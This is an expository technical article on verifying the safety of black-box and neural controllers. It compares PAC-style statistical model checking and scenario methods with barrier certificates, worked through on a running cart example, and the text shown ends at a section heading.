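# Scenario-based and statistical verification of black-box controllers, compared with barrier certificates

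## Controllers, closed loops and what a safety guarantee says

A controller is a device or program that measures a physical system at regular intervals and chooses the next action. Thermostats and autopilots are controllers, and so is the software that keeps a car in its lane. Safety verification means showing, before anyone relies on a controller, that it will not steer the system into a harmful state. Engineers have traditionally done this by analysing a mathematical model of the controller and the system. They can sometimes prove safety this way, for instance with a barrier certificate, a function whose values separate the states the system can reach from the dangerous ones. Such proofs are difficult for many newer controllers, either because engineers trained them on data instead of designing them line by line, or because nobody can model the surrounding physics accurately enough. Engineers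 then have to run the system many times and reason from the outcomes, using methods such as statistical model checking, scenario optimisation and conformal prediction. The guarantees these methods give are different in kind from a proof.

The state of a system is the list of numbers that determines how it can evolve, such as the position and speed of a vehicle. The controller turns the state into an action, and the action, the laws of motion and perhaps some random disturbance together produce the next state. Controller and system form a closed loop, which can be treated as a single dynamical system with no free input: x(k+1) = f(x(k)), where k counts time steps. *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2025) uses this form, so it can cover systems with a controller "in the loop" without a separate theory for the controller. The initial set contains the states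 from which a run may start. The unsafe set contains the states to avoid, and the two sets do not overlap. A trajectory is the sequence of states x(0), x(1), …, x(T) that one run passes through, where T is the horizon. It is safe if none of these states is in the unsafe set.

The state usually has to describe more than the machine under test. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two aircraft that must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time. This requirement concerns both aircraft, so the verifier has to examine the autopilot together with its surroundings rather than alone.

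One small system is enough to try every method on. Its state is a single number x, say the sideways offset of a cart from a painted line. Left alone, the cart keeps its offset apart from a random jolt w(k) at each step, and the controller pushes back by a tenth of the offset, so that

x(k+1) = x(k) − 0.1x(k) + w(k) = 0.9x(k) + w(k).

The jolts are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. Runs start with |x| ≤ 0.2, the unsafe set is |x| ≥ 2, and T = 100. Anyone who has the equation can calculate how safe the cart is. Each step shrinks the effect of earlier jolts by a tenth and adds a new one, so the standard deviation of x levels off at 0.1/√(1 − 0.81), or about 0.23. The unsafe set is nearly nine standard deviations from the line. The chance of being there at any single step is at most about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸, and summing over a hundred steps gives a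 failure probability below 10⁻¹⁵. Someone without the equation sees only recorded values of x, which rarely go past ±1, and has to judge how strong that evidence of safety is.

### Degrees of access

The term "black box" covers quite different situations. Corso and colleagues call a system a black box if its model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly, so a system can be a black box even to a verifier who has its complete design. They call it a white box if one can describe it analytically or in a formal modelling language, and grey boxes fall in between.

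The mildest case is an opaque network inside a known physical model. The verifier knows that the cart's next offset is x + u + w and how the jolts w behave, but a neural network picks the push u. The verifier may even have the network's weights. Analysts have formally verified properties of small networks from their weights, but Corso and colleagues judge networks with millions or billions of parameters generally too large for such techniques. The physical model still helps, because the verifier can use it to compute the successor of any state once the network's action is known.

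With a simulator that can be reset at will, the verifier cannot see the system's equations but can run it from any chosen state and record what happens, as often as the computing budget allows. The verifier can also rerun the system from the same state with fresh noise, which helps distinguish a dangerous state from one where a single run met an unlucky disturbance. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) uses such repeated draws in two of its three procedures. The procedures assume no knowledge of the dynamics or the noise, and they require observations only of a state and its successor, not of the disturbance. Some methods need less freedom to choose the starting state. Sampling pairs of successive states from across the state space requires placing the system in arbitrary states, whereas sampling whole trajectories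 requires only realistic runs, as *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2025) points out.

Verification is most restricted when the verifier has only recorded logs. Sen, Viswanathan and Agha (2004), in *Statistical Model Checking of Black-Box Probabilistic Systems*, reserve the term "black-box" for this case, in which the verifier can observe a deployed system but cannot restart it from a chosen state. Their algorithm can answer "don't know". Younes (2005), in *Probabilistic Verification for "Black-Box" Systems*, adopts the same setting and concludes that no one can guarantee a given accuracy in advance, because the verifier cannot generate more runs. The verifier instead gets a p-value, which bounds the probability of data at least this extreme if the rejected answer were true.

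Younes also shows how incomplete logs can lead a test to accept a false property. In his example, a system jumps from state 0 to state 1 after a random wait, and the property to be tested is that it jumps within 100 time units with probability at least 0.9. The true probability is about 0.63, so the property is false. Given 100 complete logs, 63 of which show the jump, the test correctly rejects the property with a p-value near 5 × 10⁻¹³. If every log instead breaks off before time 50, about 39 show the jump and the other 61 are undecided. If the analyst discards the undecided logs, all 39 that remain are successes, and the test accepts the property with a p-value of 0.016. If the analyst keeps them and allows that each could have gone either way, the possible p-values range from almost 0 to almost 1, so the test is inconclusive. A car company whose logs end whenever a human driver takes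 over would have much the same problem.

Prior knowledge can make up for scarce data. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that work from a single recorded experiment if the dynamics have a known form, such as linear, and the recording is varied enough. Without such knowledge, a logged pair of cart offsets, 0.2 followed by 0.18, is one observation about one state. If the cart had no jolts and the verifier knew that each offset was a fixed multiple of the previous one, the same pair would give the factor, 0.9, and the verifier could predict every run from its starting offset.

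### Risk and confidence

Guarantees drawn from sampled runs mostly take one form, which goes by the name PAC, for "probably approximately correct", a phrase from learning theory. For N test runs, and in the notation of Rickard and colleagues slightly simplified, it is

Pᴺ{ P{ a new run enters the unsafe set within T steps } ≤ ε } ≥ 1 − β.

With ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶, the guarantee is that, with probability at least 0.999999 over the draw of the N test runs, a further run has at most a 1% chance of entering the unsafe set within T steps. The risk ε is the upper bound on that chance, and it corresponds to "approximately correct" in the phrase "probably approximately correct". The word "probably" refers to the confidence 1 − β, the minimum probability that the test runs drawn give a bound that holds.

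The guarantee needs β as well as a bound on the risk of failure because a finite batch of runs can be unrepresentative. Suppose a controller fails in one run out of twenty. The probability that fifty test runs show no failures is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, and a tester who then announced a risk of at most 1% would be wrong despite having made no mistake in the testing. *Computing Essential Sets for Convex and Non-convex Scenario Problems* (2019) describes β as the risk of having drawn a "bad" set of samples. With 200 runs, the probability of seeing no failures falls to about 4 in 100,000, but it never reaches zero, so no amount of testing removes the need for β.

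Raising the confidence 1 − β takes few extra samples compared with lowering the risk bound ε. In a sample-size formula that Samari and colleagues quote for scenario optimisation, cutting ε to a tenth multiplies the required number of samples by ten, while cutting β to a tenth adds about 4.6/ε samples, or some 460 when ε is 0.01. They mention 10⁻¹⁰ as a feasible β. *On Repetitive Scenario Design* (2016) describes the bound on risk at such levels as holding with "practical certainty". A reader of a PAC guarantee should therefore look at ε first. A confidence of 0.999999 describes how trustworthy the bound is rather than how safe the controller is, and the bound may still permit one crash in a hundred runs.

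The event inside the inner braces depends on the method. If a tester counts failures, the event is a failure. If an algorithm has fitted a certificate to the runs, the event is usually that a new run breaks one of the certificate's conditions. A run that meets all the conditions is safe, so a bound on the probability of breaking a condition also bounds the probability of failure, though perhaps loosely.

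This arithmetic assumes that the samples are independent and identically distributed. Independence means that the outcome of one run carries no information about the next. The hundred states along one run of the cart are not a hundred independent samples, because successive offsets have a correlation of about 0.9 once the cart has settled. For a claim about whole trajectories, they count as one sample. Identical distribution means that every test run, and the future run to which the guarantee refers, is drawn from the same distribution, which can be unknown but must not change. The assumption also excludes falsification, which searches for failures by optimisation or planning. Any counterexample it finds is conclusive, but if it finds none, this reasoning gives no ε because the runs were not random draws.

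Samari and colleagues note that collecting independent runs on real equipment is slow, costly and disruptive, and that methods which need them mainly suit simulators.

The literature often calls such a sample a scenario, which can be confusing because in vehicle testing a scenario is a situation for the car to handle, such as a pedestrian stepping out between parked vans. In scenario optimisation, and from here on, a scenario is one random sample of whatever is uncertain, and it contributes one constraint to an optimisation problem. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) uses the phrase "independently sampled constraint instances". For the cart, one scenario could be a starting offset together with a hundred jolts, and the constraint could be that a candidate certificate holds along the resulting run.

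### Where the randomness comes from

Without the jolts, the system is deterministic, so each starting state leads to exactly one trajectory, which is either safe or not. The randomness then comes from the tester, who draws the starting states from some probability distribution over the initial set. The risk ε bounds the share of starting states that lead to failure, weighted by that distribution. Suppose a fault in the cart's software sent it off the line from every start between 0.199 and 0.2, inclusive, and from no other. Under a uniform draw from −0.2 to 0.2, the failure probability would be 0.001/0.4, or 0.25%. A claim of ε = 0.01 would therefore be true, but an operator who always started the cart at 0.2 would see it fail every time.

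In a noisy system, disturbances add a second source of chance, so Rickard and colleagues define the inner probability over both the starting state and the disturbances. The mathematics of the guarantee does not change, but the number becomes harder to interpret. A risk of 1% may mean that one start in a hundred always fails, or that every start fails one time in a hundred. An operator can avoid the bad starts in the first case, once they have been found, but has none to avoid in the second. *A Formal Characterization of Black-Box System Safety Performance with Scenario Sampling* (2021) raises this problem as an objection to failure rates in general, because they leave it unclear which states lead to failure. Wu and colleagues treat the two sources of chance separately. They guarantee, with a stated confidence, that at least a given fraction of states have at least a given probability of staying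 safe at the next step. However, this guarantee covers only one step, not a whole trajectory.

In the running example, the failure probability is below 10⁻¹⁵ from every permitted start, so any way of drawing the starts gives the same verdict.

### All trajectories, or nearly all

The cart shows the difference between "every trajectory is safe" and "a random trajectory is safe with probability at least 1 − ε". Without jolts, every trajectory is safe, because |x(k)| = 0.9ᵏ|x(0)| never exceeds 0.2. The same is true if no jolt can be larger than 0.19, because the offset then never exceeds 1.9. If the jolts are normally distributed, some trajectories are unsafe, because the distribution has no upper limit. A single jolt could throw the cart from the line into the unsafe set, though this is extremely improbable. A verifier who required every trajectory to be safe would have to reject this system,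 even though it fails less than once in 10¹⁵ runs.

The horizon matters for the same reason. A claim for T = 100 does not cover step 101 or any later step. Over an unlimited number of steps, this cart is certain to reach the unsafe set, although it takes more than 10¹⁷ steps on average.

The preference can reverse when the numbers are less favourable. A risk of 0.001 per run allows about a thousand failures in a million runs, and Samari and colleagues warn that such rare but critical violations may be unacceptable in practice. More data lowers the bound, but in the scenario approach ε goes to zero only as the number of samples goes to infinity. A better statistic would not solve the problem either. Five hundred uniformly drawn starts miss the faulty band between 0.199 and 0.2 with probability 0.9975⁵⁰⁰, or about 29%, and the recorded runs are then exactly those of a sound cart. Excluding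 the fault requires information that relates the tested states to their untested neighbours, such as a known limit on how fast the system's behaviour can change from one state to the next. Wu and colleagues consider strong guarantees over long horizons generally infeasible for a noisy black box when no such limit is known. A verifier who has the cart's equation can reason about all of its states at once.

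## Barrier certificates: a proof over all states

A barrier certificate is a single function B that assigns a number to every state, which lets the verifier reason about all states at once. The verifier chooses B so that its value is low wherever a run may start, is high wherever the system is unsafe, and never rises as the system moves. A run that starts low then stays low, so the verifier can conclude that it never enters the unsafe set without computing any particular run.

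Prajna and Jadbabaie (2004), in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, turned this idea into a general method of safety verification. They compare it to Lyapunov's method, in which engineers prove that a system settles at an equilibrium by finding an energy-like function that keeps falling. For a closed loop x(k+1) = f(x(k)), the conditions are

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every x in the initial set,
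- B(x) > 0 for every x in the unsafe set,
- B(f(x)) ≤ B(x) for every state x.

The proof is by induction. By the first condition, B(x(0)) ≤ 0. If B(x(k)) ≤ 0 at some step k, the third condition gives B(x(k+1)) ≤ B(x(k)) ≤ 0, so B stays at or below zero at every step. By the second condition, no state with B ≤ 0 is unsafe. The induction covers every step k, so it proves safety for all time, not only up to a horizon T.

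Prajna and Jadbabaie work in continuous time, where the third condition requires that the rate of change of B along the motion is never positive, for any disturbance within a given range. They also treat hybrid systems, which switch between modes with different equations, as a car does when it changes gear. For these systems, the certificate has one function for each mode, and a further condition prevents a switch from changing the certificate's value from non-positive to positive. In every case, the proof covers only runs that stay in the region where the conditions hold.

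Without jolts, one line of algebra proves the cart safe. With B(x) = x² − 1, every permitted start has B ≤ −0.96, every unsafe state has B ≥ 3, and one step changes B by 0.81x² − x² = −0.19x², which is never positive. The proof covers every start between −0.2 and 0.2, with no sampling and no β. Random starts could miss the faulty band near 0.2, but a verifier whose equation included the fault would catch it, because no function B can go from a non-positive value at the start to a positive value at an unsafe state without ever rising.

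With jolts of at most 0.19, the cart can never get past 1.9, which we can express as B(x) ≤ 0 with B(x) = |x| − 1.9. This function breaks the third condition because a jolt at x = 0 can raise B from −1.9 to −1.71. The induction still works if every state with B ≤ 0 is followed by another state with B ≤ 0, which is true here because 0.9 × 1.9 + 0.19 = 1.9. Prajna and Jadbabaie offer a similar choice between a stronger and a weaker condition in continuous time, where the weaker one restricts B's rate of change only where B = 0. More functions satisfy the weaker condition, but they are harder to search for. Under the stronger condition, any weighted average of two certificates is also a certificate, so the certificates form a convex set, which standard optimisation can search efficiently.

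The weaker condition, as Prajna and Jadbabaie state it, does not always prevent a system from crossing into states where B is positive. Suppose a point moves to the right at speed 1, and B(x) = x³. B is zero only at x = 0, where its rate of change, 3x², is also zero, so the condition holds. Yet the point travels from x = −1, where B is negative, to x = 1, where B is positive. Requiring a strictly negative rate of change wherever B is zero prevents such crossings.

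### Bounding the probability of failure

No such certificate exists for the cart with normally distributed jolts, because some of its runs are unsafe. The verifier can still bound the probability of failure. Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas extended the method to random systems in *Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (2004). The natural extension requires that B does not rise on average, and gives a bound for all time. Jagtap, Soudjani and Zamani point out in *Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2018) that this assumes the noise vanishes at the equilibrium. The cart's jolts are as strong on the line as anywhere else, and it is certain to reach the unsafe set eventually, so no valid all-time bound can be below 1.

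For a finite horizon, B may rise on average by a constant c at each step. The conditions become

- B(x) ≥ 0 for every state x,
- B(x) ≥ 1 for every x in the unsafe set,
- B(x) ≤ γ for every x in the initial set,
- E[B(x(k+1)) | x(k) = x] ≤ B(x) + c for every state x,

where E[· | x(k) = x] denotes the expected value given the current state. If they hold, the probability of entering the unsafe set within T steps is at most γ + cT. Jagtap and colleagues prove this for discrete time, and a function that meets the last condition is called a c-martingale.

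The proof uses a quantity that cannot grow on average, M(k) = B(x(k)) + c(T − k). Each step raises the first term by at most c on average and lowers the second by exactly c, so the expected value of M(k+1), given the state at step k, is at most M(k). Such a process is called a supermartingale. Suppose each run stops at its first unsafe state, or at step T if it has not reached one. Stopping early cannot raise the expected value, so the expected value of M when the run stops is at most M(0) ≤ γ + cT. At that point, M is at least 1 if the state is unsafe, because B ≥ 1 there and c(T − k) ≥ 0, and at least 0 otherwise. Its expected value is therefore at least the probability of failure, so that probability is at most γ + cT.

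The result holds from every permitted initial state, so it does not depend on how a tester would sample those states. It has no confidence level because the verifier draws no samples.

### The cart with its equation known

The simplest candidate for the cart is B(x) = x²/4, which reaches 1 at the edge of the unsafe set. At the start |x| ≤ 0.2, so γ = 0.04/4 = 0.01. The jolts have variance 0.01, so the expected value of B after one step is (0.81x² + 0.01)/4, and the expected increase is 0.0025 − 0.0475x². This is largest at x = 0, so c = 0.0025. Over a hundred steps the bound is 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.26.

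For B(x) = x⁴/16, γ falls to 0.0001. The expected value of (0.9x + w)⁴ is 0.6561x⁴ + 0.0486x² + 0.0003, so the expected increase in B is (−0.3439x⁴ + 0.0486x² + 0.0003)/16. It peaks near |x| = 0.27 at about 0.000126, and the bound is about 0.013. The same calculation works for steeper functions:

| B(x) | γ | c | γ + 100c |
|---|---|---|---|
| x²/4 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.26 |
| x⁴/16 | 0.0001 | 0.000126 | 0.013 |
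| x⁶/64 | 0.000001 | 0.0000187 | 0.0019 |
| exp(8.5(x² − 4)) | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 7.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 7.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

The cart is the same in every row, and its true failure probability is below 10⁻¹⁵. All four bounds are correct, so they differ only because of the template, the family of functions from which the verifier picks B. No quadratic function gives a bound below 0.26. A quadratic falls too slowly towards the line, so its value during the cart's normal, harmless wobble is a noticeable fraction of its value at a crash. With the exponential function, that fraction is almost zero.

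The bound also adds the largest expected one-step increase in B at every step. With B = x²/4, this increase of 0.0025 occurs only on the line itself, and beyond about 0.23 on either side B is expected to fall. Because the theorem does not use this fall, γ + cT reaches 1 after 396 steps and then gives no information. In *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control*, Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan (2019) account for the fall by requiring the expected next value of B to be at most B(x)/α + β, with α ≥ 1. Setting α = 1 gives the c-martingale condition, and they show that the more general bound is never worse. If α is greater than 1 and β is small enough, the failure probability is at most 1 − (1 − γ)(1 − β)ᵀ. For the cart with B = x²/4, this lowers the bound from 0.26 to 0.23, a far smaller improvement than changing the template gives.

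The same bound can be used for more than avoiding one unsafe set. Jagtap and colleagues break a requirement about the order of events into problems of reaching one set from another, find a certificate for each, and combine the bounds. *Quantitative Verification of Constrained Occupation Time for Stochastic Discrete-time Systems* (2026) uses barrier functions to bound the probability that a system visits a target at least a given number of times while staying safe.

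### Finding a certificate by sum-of-squares programming

Guessing B is easy for the cart. Prajna and Jadbabaie acknowledge that, in general, it is hard even to prove that a given function meets the conditions. They therefore consider only systems with polynomial equations, and initial and unsafe sets described by polynomial inequalities, and they look for a polynomial B. Each condition then requires some polynomial to be non-negative.

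Deciding whether a polynomial is non-negative everywhere is still NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient general method. It is easier to test the stricter requirement that the polynomial be a sum of squares of other polynomials, which ensures that it is never negative. For B = x⁴/16 and the smallest allowed c, the last condition on the cart requires 0.3439x⁴ − 0.0486x² + 0.0017 ≥ 0. Up to rounding, the left side is 0.3439(x² − 0.0707)², which anyone can check by multiplying out.

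A computer finds such decompositions by writing the polynomial as Z(x)ᵀQZ(x), where Z(x) lists products of powers of the state variables and Q is a symmetric matrix. The polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when some valid Q has no negative eigenvalues. Semidefinite programming, a well-developed branch of convex optimisation, can search for Q and the unknown coefficients of B together. Some conditions apply only on part of the state space, such as the requirement that B(x) ≤ γ on the initial set. If that set consists of the states where s(x) ≥ 0, the solver searches for a sum of squares λ(x) such that γ − B(x) − λ(x)s(x) is also a sum of squares, which forces B(x) ≤ γ wherever s(x) ≥ 0. For normally distributed noise, the expected next value of B is a polynomial because the moments of a normal distribution have a simple formula.

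The amount of computation depends mainly on the size of Q. For a polynomial of degree 2d in n variables, Q can have as many as (n + d)!/(n! d!) rows. For degree 4, that is 6 rows with two state variables, 66 with ten and 1,326 with fifty. Prajna and Jadbabaie note that for fixed degrees the computation grows only polynomially with the number of state variables. Methods that divide the state space into cells scale worse, since a hundred cells along each of ten axes make 10²⁰ cells.

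But the degree rarely stays low, because in discrete time the third condition contains B(f(x)), whose degree is the product of the degrees of B and f. If B has degree 4 and f has degree 3, the polynomial has degree 12, and with ten state variables Q can have 8,008 rows. Santoyo and colleagues observe that higher-degree barriers tend to give tighter bounds but take longer to compute, which is the trade-off in the table above. If α, β and the controller are all unknown, the problem is no longer convex, so for verification they fix the controller and try a series of values for α.

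### Neural certificates and the counterexample loop

A verifier may want to replace a polynomial template with a neural network, which can represent a much wider range of functions and needs only sampled states and their successors for training. But a network that meets the barrier conditions at every training point can still violate them between those points.

*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes the usual remedy, counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. A learner trains a candidate B on a finite set of states, with a loss that penalises violations of the conditions. A checker then searches the whole state space for a state where B violates them. If it finds one, it adds that state to the training set and the learner tries again. If the checker proves that no such state exists, B is a valid certificate, regardless of how the learner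 found it.

The checker is usually a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that takes a logical formula about real numbers and either finds values that make it true or proves that there are none. Here the formula is true if at least one condition fails at x. The solver needs a formula for the system as well as for the network, so the method depends on a model. Some researchers replace the solver with a statistical check on samples, which gives a weaker guarantee.

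In *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics*, Wooding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a certificate for a system with two state variables. The system contains exponentials and squared sines and cosines, so a direct sum-of-squares search cannot handle it. They recovered its equation from a single noise-free recording, given a list of every term that could appear. The certificate is a network with one hidden layer of four units, trained on 1,000 sampled states. The SMT solver dReal rejected the first candidate, which was too high on part of the initial set and too low in a corner of the unsafe set. They added 20 points near the counterexample and retrained, and dReal found no violation in the second candidate. A polynomial system, also with two state variables, took seven rounds.

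The loop is not guaranteed to end. Wooding and colleagues let it run until the solver accepts a candidate or someone stops it, and they write that the approach's existing scalability limits remain. Abate also writes that scalable methods are acutely needed.

### What a neural controller adds

If the controller is also a network, the checker has to handle a composition in which the state enters the controller, the controller's output enters the equations of motion, and the result enters B. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the difficulty to the interaction between the network and the dynamics. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass positive inputs unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Each unit whose input can have either sign doubles the number of cases an exact method may have to distinguish, so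 a hundred such units allow up to about 10³⁰ combinations. The network is also not a polynomial, so a sum-of-squares program needs a polynomial approximation with a guaranteed error bound.

Bound propagation avoids the case distinctions by accepting looser bounds. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong et al., 2026) describes how a leading tool of this kind works. To show that F(x) > 0 throughout a box of states, the tool bounds each nonlinear operation in F between two straight lines. It then works backwards from the output to the input, combining these lines into a linear function that is nowhere above F in the box. The minimum of a linear function over a box is at a corner, so it is easy to compute. If the minimum is positive, the condition holds throughout the box. If not, the tool splits the box and repeats the calculation on the pieces, where the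 lines fit more closely.

The noise-free cart shows why the splitting matters. Take B(x) = x², and suppose the checker has to show that x² − 0.81x² is positive for x between 1 and 2. Bounding the two terms separately gives a range from −2.24 to 3.19, which is inconclusive. Bounding them with straight lines is tighter: x² is at least 3x − 2.25 and 0.81x² is at most 2.43x − 1.62, so the difference is at least 0.57x − 0.63. This lower bound is −0.06 at x = 1, so the check narrowly fails. After one split at 1.5, the same method gives lower bounds of about 0.13 and 0.37, which proves the condition on both halves.

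The tool returns "verified", "falsified" or, if the time limit runs out first, "unknown". Li and colleagues argue that SMT solvers, integer programming and sum-of-squares methods scale poorly largely because they make little use of graphics processors, whereas bound propagation can process tens of thousands of boxes at once. Splitting still takes a lot of computation in high dimensions. Cutting every axis into four gives 16 boxes for two state variables and about 10¹² for twenty. Splitting only where necessary delays this growth but doesn't prevent it. The tool also accepts only boxes, while many certificates need to hold only where B is below some level. Li and colleagues therefore use the tool to check that each state in the box either lies above the level or satisfies the condition.

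Akinwande and colleagues describe a similar trade-off among methods for computing the reachable states of such systems. Methods that propagate sets of states handle more dimensions but are less precise than methods that encode the problem exactly, which require much more computation. They consider certificates an attractive alternative, but say that certificates are often hard to compute in practice.

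### k-inductive certificates

Much of the difficulty comes from requiring B never to rise. A k-inductive certificate allows it to rise for a while. In the form that Wooding and colleagues use, the conditions are

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every x in the initial set,
- B(x) > (k − 1)ε for every x in the unsafe set,
- B rises by at most ε in one step, wherever B(x) ≤ (k − 1)ε,
- B is no higher after k steps than before them, wherever B(x) ≤ 0.

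In these conditions, ε is the most that B can rise in one step, not a risk. B ≤ 0 holds at the start of a run and every k steps after that. Between these times, B can rise by at most ε on each of k − 1 steps, so it never exceeds (k − 1)ε and the run never becomes unsafe. With k = 1, the conditions reduce to those of an ordinary certificate.

One system with two state variables takes (x₁, x₂) to (1.2x₂, 0.5x₁), so it moves from (0, 1) to (1.2, 0) and then to (0, 0.6). The larger of |x₁| and |x₂| grows before it shrinks, so max(|x₁|, |x₂|) − 1 is not an ordinary certificate. Over any two steps, however, both variables shrink to 60% of their size. With k = 2 and ε = 0.25, the same function therefore proves that if both variables start between −1 and 1, neither ever exceeds 1.25 in absolute value. An ordinary certificate also exists, but it has to weight the two variables differently, so a search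 limited to the unweighted function would miss it. But the relaxation requires the unsafe set to lie further from the initial set and the checker to handle k steps of the dynamics at once. For polynomial systems, each extra step multiplies the degree again.

Wooding and colleagues tested whether their four-unit network, which is valid for k = 2, also meets the ordinary conditions. dReal found a small region where it does not. They conclude that only the k-inductive conditions could have given them a valid solution, but the test only rules out this particular function as an ordinary certificate, and another function might still be one. They also report that k-inductive certificates generally took fewer rounds of the loop than ordinary ones, which is a better reason for using them.

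### When the search fails

Failing to find a certificate doesn't show whether the system is safe, as Samari and colleagues stress. Suppose the cart's failure probability had to be at most 1%. A search over quadratics would fail, because the best one gives an upper bound of 26%, yet x⁶/64 gives a bound well below 1%.

For a system with finitely many states, a failed search for a barrier certificate proves that the system is unsafe. *On the Necessity of Barrier Certificates* (Prajna and Rantzer, 2005) gives an example with four states, where state 1 is the start and state 4 is unsafe. The system can move from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 2 to 4. A certificate is a list of four numbers, one for each state, that do not rise along any move, with a higher number at 4 than at 1. Finding one is a linear program, and its companion problem, the dual, is to send one unit of flow from state 1 to state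 4. A certificate exists exactly when no path from 1 to 4 does. Here the path 1, 2, 4 exists, so there is no certificate. If the move between 2 and 4 ran the other way, there would be one.

Prajna and Rantzer extend the argument to continuous systems without noise. They prove that such a system is safe if and only if it has a certificate, provided that the sets are closed and bounded and that some smooth function strictly decreases along the motion everywhere in the region. The second requirement excludes any region that contains an equilibrium, although they show how to cut out a neighbourhood of the equilibrium and keep the result. For a safe system that meets these conditions, the theorem guarantees a certificate among all continuously differentiable functions, but no computer can search all of these. A real search covers polynomials up to some degree, or networks of some size, within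 a limited computing budget.

A counterexample from the loop also does not show that the system is unsafe. It is a state at which one candidate certificate violates a condition, and the system may pass through that state harmlessly or never reach it. Only a run from a permitted initial state into the unsafe set would prove the system unsafe.

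## Statistical model checking: counting failures in independent runs

Statistical model checking looks for such runs by simulation, and if it finds none, it still gives an upper bound on the probability of failure. The verifier writes down the property, runs the closed loop many times with fresh randomness, marks each run as a pass or a failure, and estimates the probability of failure from the count. This doesn't require the system's equations. The number of runs depends on the risk and confidence required, not on the number of state variables, so a system with a hundred state variables needs no more runs than the cart, though each run may take longer.

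In *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling* (2002), Younes and Simmons proposed the method for systems whose dynamics are too complex for symbolic or numerical analysis. They used a statistical test to decide whether a property holds with at least a given probability. Hérault et al. (2004) instead estimated the probability itself. They applied their tool, APMC, to a standard problem in which 500 philosophers around a table compete for shared forks, a system with far too many states to list.

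### From a property to passes and failures

The verifier states the property in temporal logic, a formal language for claims about the order and timing of events. The main building block in Younes and Simmons's version is "φ₁ U≤t φ₂", which means that φ₂ becomes true within time t and φ₁ stays true until then. For the cart, (|x| < 1) U≤20 (|x| < 0.1) requires the offset to fall below 0.1 within 20 steps without first reaching 1. Safety over the horizon is the negation of an "until" formula in which |x| ≥ 2 becomes true within 100 steps.

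A monitor, a small program that reads the states as the simulator produces them, checks whether each run satisfies the formula. It reports a pass as soon as φ₂ holds. If φ₁ becomes false or time runs out first, it immediately reports a failure. The simulator can stop after either result. Younes and Simmons require the time limit because without it, a run that has not yet failed might never produce a verdict.

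The monitor can make mistakes if the formula contains a second probability. Suppose the cart must never enter a state from which it has more than a 5% chance of going off the track. The monitor then has to do a separate statistical test at each state along the run, and some of these tests will give the wrong answer. Younes and Simmons adjust the outer test to allow for this, which requires more runs. They also show that the verifier can accept n requirements together with a total error of at most β by testing each one at β/n, because the chances of wrongly accepting any of them add up.

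### Bounds from a fixed number of runs

Suppose N independent runs all pass. If the true failure probability is p, this happens with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is greater than some ε, it happens with probability less than (1 − ε)ᴺ. The verifier sets (1 − ε)ᴺ = β and solves for ε:

ε = 1 − β^(1/N).

If p exceeds ε, the probability of N clean runs is below β, so the chance of wrongly claiming that the risk is at most ε is also below β. When ε is small, the formula is close to ε = ln(1/β)/N, or 4.6/N at 99% confidence. At that confidence, showing that the risk is at most 0.001 takes 4,603 clean runs, and showing that it is at most 10⁻⁹ takes about 4.6 billion. The cart's true risk is below 10⁻¹⁵, but 5,000 clean runs support only a bound of about 0.0009.

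The derivation multiplies N probabilities, so the runs must be independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, study the case where a failure makes the next run more likely to fail. If nine failures in ten are followed by another, failures cluster, so even an unreliable system often has long stretches without one. The required number of runs then rises from 4,603 to about 46,000.

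When some runs fail, the verifier can use the exact binomial bound of Clopper and Pearson. For K failures in N runs, the upper bound is the value of ε at which K or fewer failures would have probability β:

Σ C(N, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ = β, summed over i = 0, …, K.

With K = 0, this is the zero-failure formula. Bounding the risk at 0.001 with 99% confidence takes about 6,640 runs if the plan allows one failure and about 8,400 if it allows two. For a two-sided interval, the verifier assigns β/2 to each end and finds the lower limit in the same way, using the probability of K or more failures. Five failures in 1,000 runs give a 99% interval from about 0.1% to 1.4%.

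Many tools use a simpler bound, which Okamoto proved for proportions and Hoeffding for bounded quantities in general. The observed failure rate differs from the true one by at least a margin h with probability at most 2exp(−2Nh²). Setting this equal to β gives N = ln(2/β)/(2h²), which is 26,492 runs for a margin of ±0.01 at 99% confidence. The number is the same whether the system fails half the time or almost never, although outcomes vary much less in the second case. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) compares Hoeffding's bound with the Clopper–Pearson interval at 95% confidence and the same margin. Hoeffding's bound needs 18,445 runs, and the Clopper–Pearson interval needs at most 9,701, when the failure rate is one half. The difference is much larger for rare failures, and Hoeffding's inequality would require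 2.3 million runs without a failure to show a risk of at most 0.001 at 99% confidence. The inequality is still useful when each run gives a bounded number, such as a capped penalty, instead of a pass or failure.

Budde and colleagues call a method sound if it reaches the stated confidence for every possible value of the true probability. The textbook interval based on the normal distribution is not sound. If no run fails, the interval has zero width, implying that failure is impossible. In their survey of tools, five of the eight that accept a fixed number of runs used a sound method for probabilities by default, compared with only two of the ten that let the user set a precision instead.

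### Deciding as the runs come in

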